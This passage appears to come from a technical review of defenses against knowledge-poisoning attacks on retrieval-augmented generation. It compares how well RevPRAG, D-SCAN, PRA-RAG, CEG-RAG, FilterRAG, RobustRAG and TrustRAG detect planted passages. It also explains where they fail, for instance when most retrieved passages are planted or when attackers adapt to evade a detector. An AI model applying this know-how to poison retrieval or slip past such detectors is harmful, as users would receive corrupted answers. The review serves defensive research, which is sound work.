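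D-SCAN's scores in the table come from ten sampled answers per question. With one answer, its AUC was 0.80 to 0.88, still well above RevPRAG's. But unlike RevPRAG, D-SCAN can run only after the model has written an answer.

### Why RevPRAG may have scored so low

Ren and colleagues had more reason to tune their own detector than a competitor's. They do not state how they trained RevPRAG, and refer readers to their code for implementation details. They also used a different retriever from Tan and colleagues (E5) and a newer language model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct).

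The number of planted passages probably isn't the reason. Tan and colleagues also tested RevPRAG on HotpotQA with two planted passages out of five, and reported a TPR of 97.1% to 99.5% and an FPR of 0.5% to 4.7%. For a detector that outputs only a label, the AUC is the average of the TPR and the share of clean cases it doesn't flag, so these results correspond to an AUC of at least 0.97. Even RevPRAG's worst published results on unfamiliar questions correspond to an AUC of about 0.87.

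Different labelling is a more likely explanation. Ren and colleagues count a case as poisoned whenever its prompt contains planted passages, even if the attack fails and the model answers correctly. They therefore count it as an error when RevPRAG leaves such a case unflagged, although that is correct by RevPRAG's definition.

The clean cases may differ too. Tan and colleagues measure false alarms only on correct answers, whereas Ren and colleagues define a clean case by its passages and do not mention checking the answer. Many of those answers could be wrong. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by RevPRAG's lead author, reports that an ordinary RAG system running Mistral 7B answered only 55% of HotpotQA questions correctly without any attack. It is unclear how RevPRAG's main detector would label such mistakes.

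A second score in the D-SCAN paper somewhat supports this explanation. RevPRAG's F1, which combines the share of poisoned cases caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.76 to 0.79. If Ren and colleagues computed both the AUC and F1 from RevPRAG's labels, the detector must have caught about 90% of poisoned cases while flagging 42% to 46% of clean ones. Most of its errors would then be false alarms. Wrong answers to clean questions might explain these, but failed attacks can't.

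The outside result therefore suggests that Tan and colleagues' figures apply to a narrower task than an operator would face, since a working system also encounters failed attacks and makes ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

Ren and colleagues' test appears to be the only outside test of RevPRAG so far. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defenses against 13 attacks, but RevPRAG was not among them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026), a study of how to evaluate defenses, does not include it either.

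### Confident answers and the idea of a knowledge conflict

Ren and colleagues also measured how confident Llama 3.1 was in its answers to 2Wiki questions. When the prompt contained planted passages, the model gave a higher average probability to the tokens it wrote, and its ten sampled answers to each question were more alike.

This fits poorly with the explanation in RevPRAG's first preprint, that poisoned text conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the conflict split the model's probability between "Everest" and "Fuji", the model should have been less confident and its answers should have varied more.

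The finding doesn't rule out a conflict, because one could appear in the model's activations even when the model is confident in the planted answer. But a simpler explanation for the confidence is that the planted answer may be easier to find, since a PoisonedRAG passage states it outright, whereas a clean 2Wiki case requires the model to combine facts from several documents. That difference could also affect the activations, and RevPRAG could learn to detect it even if there were no conflict.

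### What other defenses do about a planted passage

RevPRAG only flags an answer. Other defenses try to find the planted passage, restore a correct answer, or both.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the language model answer separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A single planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of these answers. Running the model several times makes RobustRAG slower. Tan, Zheng and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds per question, compared with about 6 seconds for PRA-RAG.

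PRA-RAG compares the passages before the model answers. It retrieves more passages than it needs, typically eight, and forms every possible group of three. It represents each group as a vector and looks for the group at the center of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It then gives the model a weighted average of the vectors for that group's passages. On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, while RobustRAG cut it to 24%. But the system answered only 37% of questions correctly with PRA-RAG, compared with 56% with RobustRAG.

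The Attention-Variance Filter uses the same kind of signal as D-SCAN, but also removes the passages it flags. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) score each passage by the attention its most-attended tokens receive from the answer, and flag passages with unusually high scores. They report up to about 20% higher accuracy than other defenses. If the answering model is closed, the operator can take the attention weights from an open model instead. RevPRAG might also work with activations from an open model if most of its signal comes from the retrieved text, but Tan and colleagues do not report trying this.

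CEG-RAG is the closest defense to RevPRAG in that it also reads activations, but they come from a reranker, a separate model that reads each passage together with the question and reorders the search results. An operator can run a reranker even when the answering model belongs to another company. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, report that CEG-RAG detects more than 85% of poisoned sets of passages, with very few false alarms. This is lower than the 98% in RevPRAG's abstract, but CEG-RAG also locates the suspicious passages and replaces them before the model answers, which reduced attack success by 89% on average.

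FilterRAG needs no access to the answering model's internal values. A smaller language model answers the question from each passage in turn. FilterRAG then counts how often words related to the question or that answer appear in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it. A passage with 40 different words in which such words appear 12 times would score 0.3, above the default limit of 0.2, so FilterRAG would remove it. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that FilterRAG cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 88% to 3% for GPT-3.5. But the score depends on how PoisonedRAG composes its passages, and the paper tests no other attack. It compares FilterRAG with RevPRAG only on features, such as the access each method needs, not performance.

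| Defense | What it reads | Needs the answering model's internal values? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Activations | Yes | Flags the answer |
| D-SCAN | Attention weights | Yes | Flags the case and can point to a passage |
| Attention-Variance Filter | Attention weights | Yes, or those of an open substitute | Removes passages |
| CEG-RAG | Reranker activations | No | Replaces passages |
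| FilterRAG | Density of related words | No | Removes passages |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate passages | No | Combines the answers |
| PRA-RAG | Vectors for groups of passages | No | Selects and averages passages |

A defense that changes the model's input can turn a good answer into a bad one. Dahal and Xiong studied this risk in TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and has the model check the rest against its own knowledge. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, their adapted version removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others. Some responses mentioned the false answer only to reject it, so Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and counted 16 attacks that TrustRAG had prevented and 6 that it had introduced. RevPRAG avoids this risk because it leaves the answer unchanged, so its only mistakes are missed attacks and false alarms.

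### When most of the passages are planted

A defense that compares passages with one another needs most of them to be clean. It can notice one passage that names Fuji when four others name Everest, but nothing stands out when all five name Fuji. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages, and note that if the attacker controls half or more, no defense can guarantee protection without an outside source of truth.

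PRA-RAG's limit is stricter, because its guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted text. Eight passages form 56 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 35 groups clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. Tan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale poisoning could defeat the method, but argue that such poisoning would be expensive.

Dahal and Xiong tested two simple detectors that look for unusual differences among the retrieval scores of the five passages, with thresholds set to give about 1% false alarms. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, neither caught any of the 96. This is probably because one planted passage scores noticeably higher than the clean passages, while five planted passages score much like one another. The results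 were similar when Mistral 7B wrote the answers, with one detector falling from 78 of 80 to 0 of 100.

Their adapted version of RobustRAG also declined. Among HotpotQA responses that a language-model judge could classify clearly, the share endorsing the attacker's answer rose from 38% with one planted passage to 71% with five.

Detection based on attention could have the same weakness. If five planted passages each received a fifth of the model's attention, D-SCAN's entropy would be 1.61, the same as for five clean passages with equal shares. Ren and colleagues tested only two planted passages out of five, so their results don't show whether D-SCAN's other measures would compensate.

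These comparisons fail in RevPRAG's default test, where Tan and colleagues found that all five retrieved passages were usually planted. On HotpotQA, RevPRAG's TPR ranged from 96.3% to 99.5% with one to four planted passages, and it was about as high in the default test. This is an advantage over methods that rely on most passages being clean.

However, Tan and colleagues may have trained a new detector for each number of planted passages in these tests. For GPT2-XL, the FPR was 1.1% with two planted passages and 4.9% with one. Clean cases contain no planted passages, so a single detector tested on the same clean cases would have the same FPR each time. An operator wouldn't know in advance how many passages had been planted, and would need one detector that works for all of these numbers.

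When there is no clean passage for comparison, RevPRAG's signal must come from what the model learned in training or from traces in the planted text. TrustRAG's results suggest that the model's own knowledge can help. With five planted passages, only about 10% of clearly classified responses on HotpotQA and 3% on Natural Questions endorsed the attacker's answer. But it isn't clear how useful TrustRAG's answers were. On 200 HotpotQA questions with clean passages, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases, compared with 80 for the undefended system.

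Zhang and colleagues added more texts containing the correct answer to the Natural Questions database, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, then to 3% after a larger addition. An attacker can most easily fill all five places when the subject is obscure, because fewer such texts exist. The model is also likely to know least about these subjects from its training, so RevPRAG would have to rely mostly on traces of how the attacker wrote the passages.

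### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid the signs it looks for. In the first version of their paper, Tan and colleagues criticized other defenses for failing once their methods became public, and wrote that RevPRAG could be shared openly "without the risk of being easily circumvented by adaptive attacks". In the final version, they concede that releasing the code may lead to such attacks.

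Neither version reports a test against an attacker who tries to evade RevPRAG, and the three attacks that Tan and colleagues used were not designed to evade it. Choudhary and colleagues did test their attention-based filter against attacks adapted to it, which succeeded up to 35% of the time.
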